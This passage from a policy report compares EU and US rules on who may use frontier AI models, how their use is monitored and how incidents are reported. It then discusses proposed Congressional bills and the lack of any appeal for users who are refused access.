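| | Who may use the model | Watching how people use it | Reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No specific rule | Developer must keep track of serious incidents | To the EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
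| EU code of practice | Vetting and gradual release are options | Monitoring after release | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | No specific rule | Developer must publish how it identifies and handles critical incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Government and developer may choose early users together | No rule | No rule |

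These laws mainly bind developers, so a company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model escapes most of the duties. They also set a high threshold for reporting. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The harm done by the criminal who used Claude Code to extort 17 organisations was probably well below that threshold, so the public learned of the case because Anthropic chose to publish it.

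The federal government has instead relied on pressure and agreement. In October its new AI task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines under a nonbinding accord (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, quoting Semafor). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and to January deadlines for control standards and reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could check whether a company follows its own access rules, but the company would be its client and could replace it.

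*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model, making the present informal practice law. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost as soon as it passed, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to apply.

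### What a refused user can do

None of the rules in force gives a user who is refused access to a model a right to that access or to an independent review of the refusal. The AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain that its developer has broken the Act, but refusing a customer doesn't break it. The American executive order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government or "any other person".

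Older laws help in some cases. A customer can sue if the provider breaks their contract, and American law forbids companies from refusing a contract because of the customer's race. A rival could complain to a competition authority, although such cases often take years. Legion's lawsuit shows that a company can at least challenge a government order in court. But none of this would help a competent security researcher whom a provider rejects because it cannot confirm their work history.

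Providers could offer that researcher an outside appeal without disclosing their methods to applicants or the public. The reviewer would see the application and the provider's confidential reasons, and could overturn the decision. If a cybersecurity programme rejected 2,000 people a year and a quarter of them appealed, the appeals would take 1,000 hours at two hours each, less than a year's work for one person. Appeals would be far too expensive to offer for every free account that a provider closes, so they would make most sense for restricted capabilities and for customers whose business depends on access.
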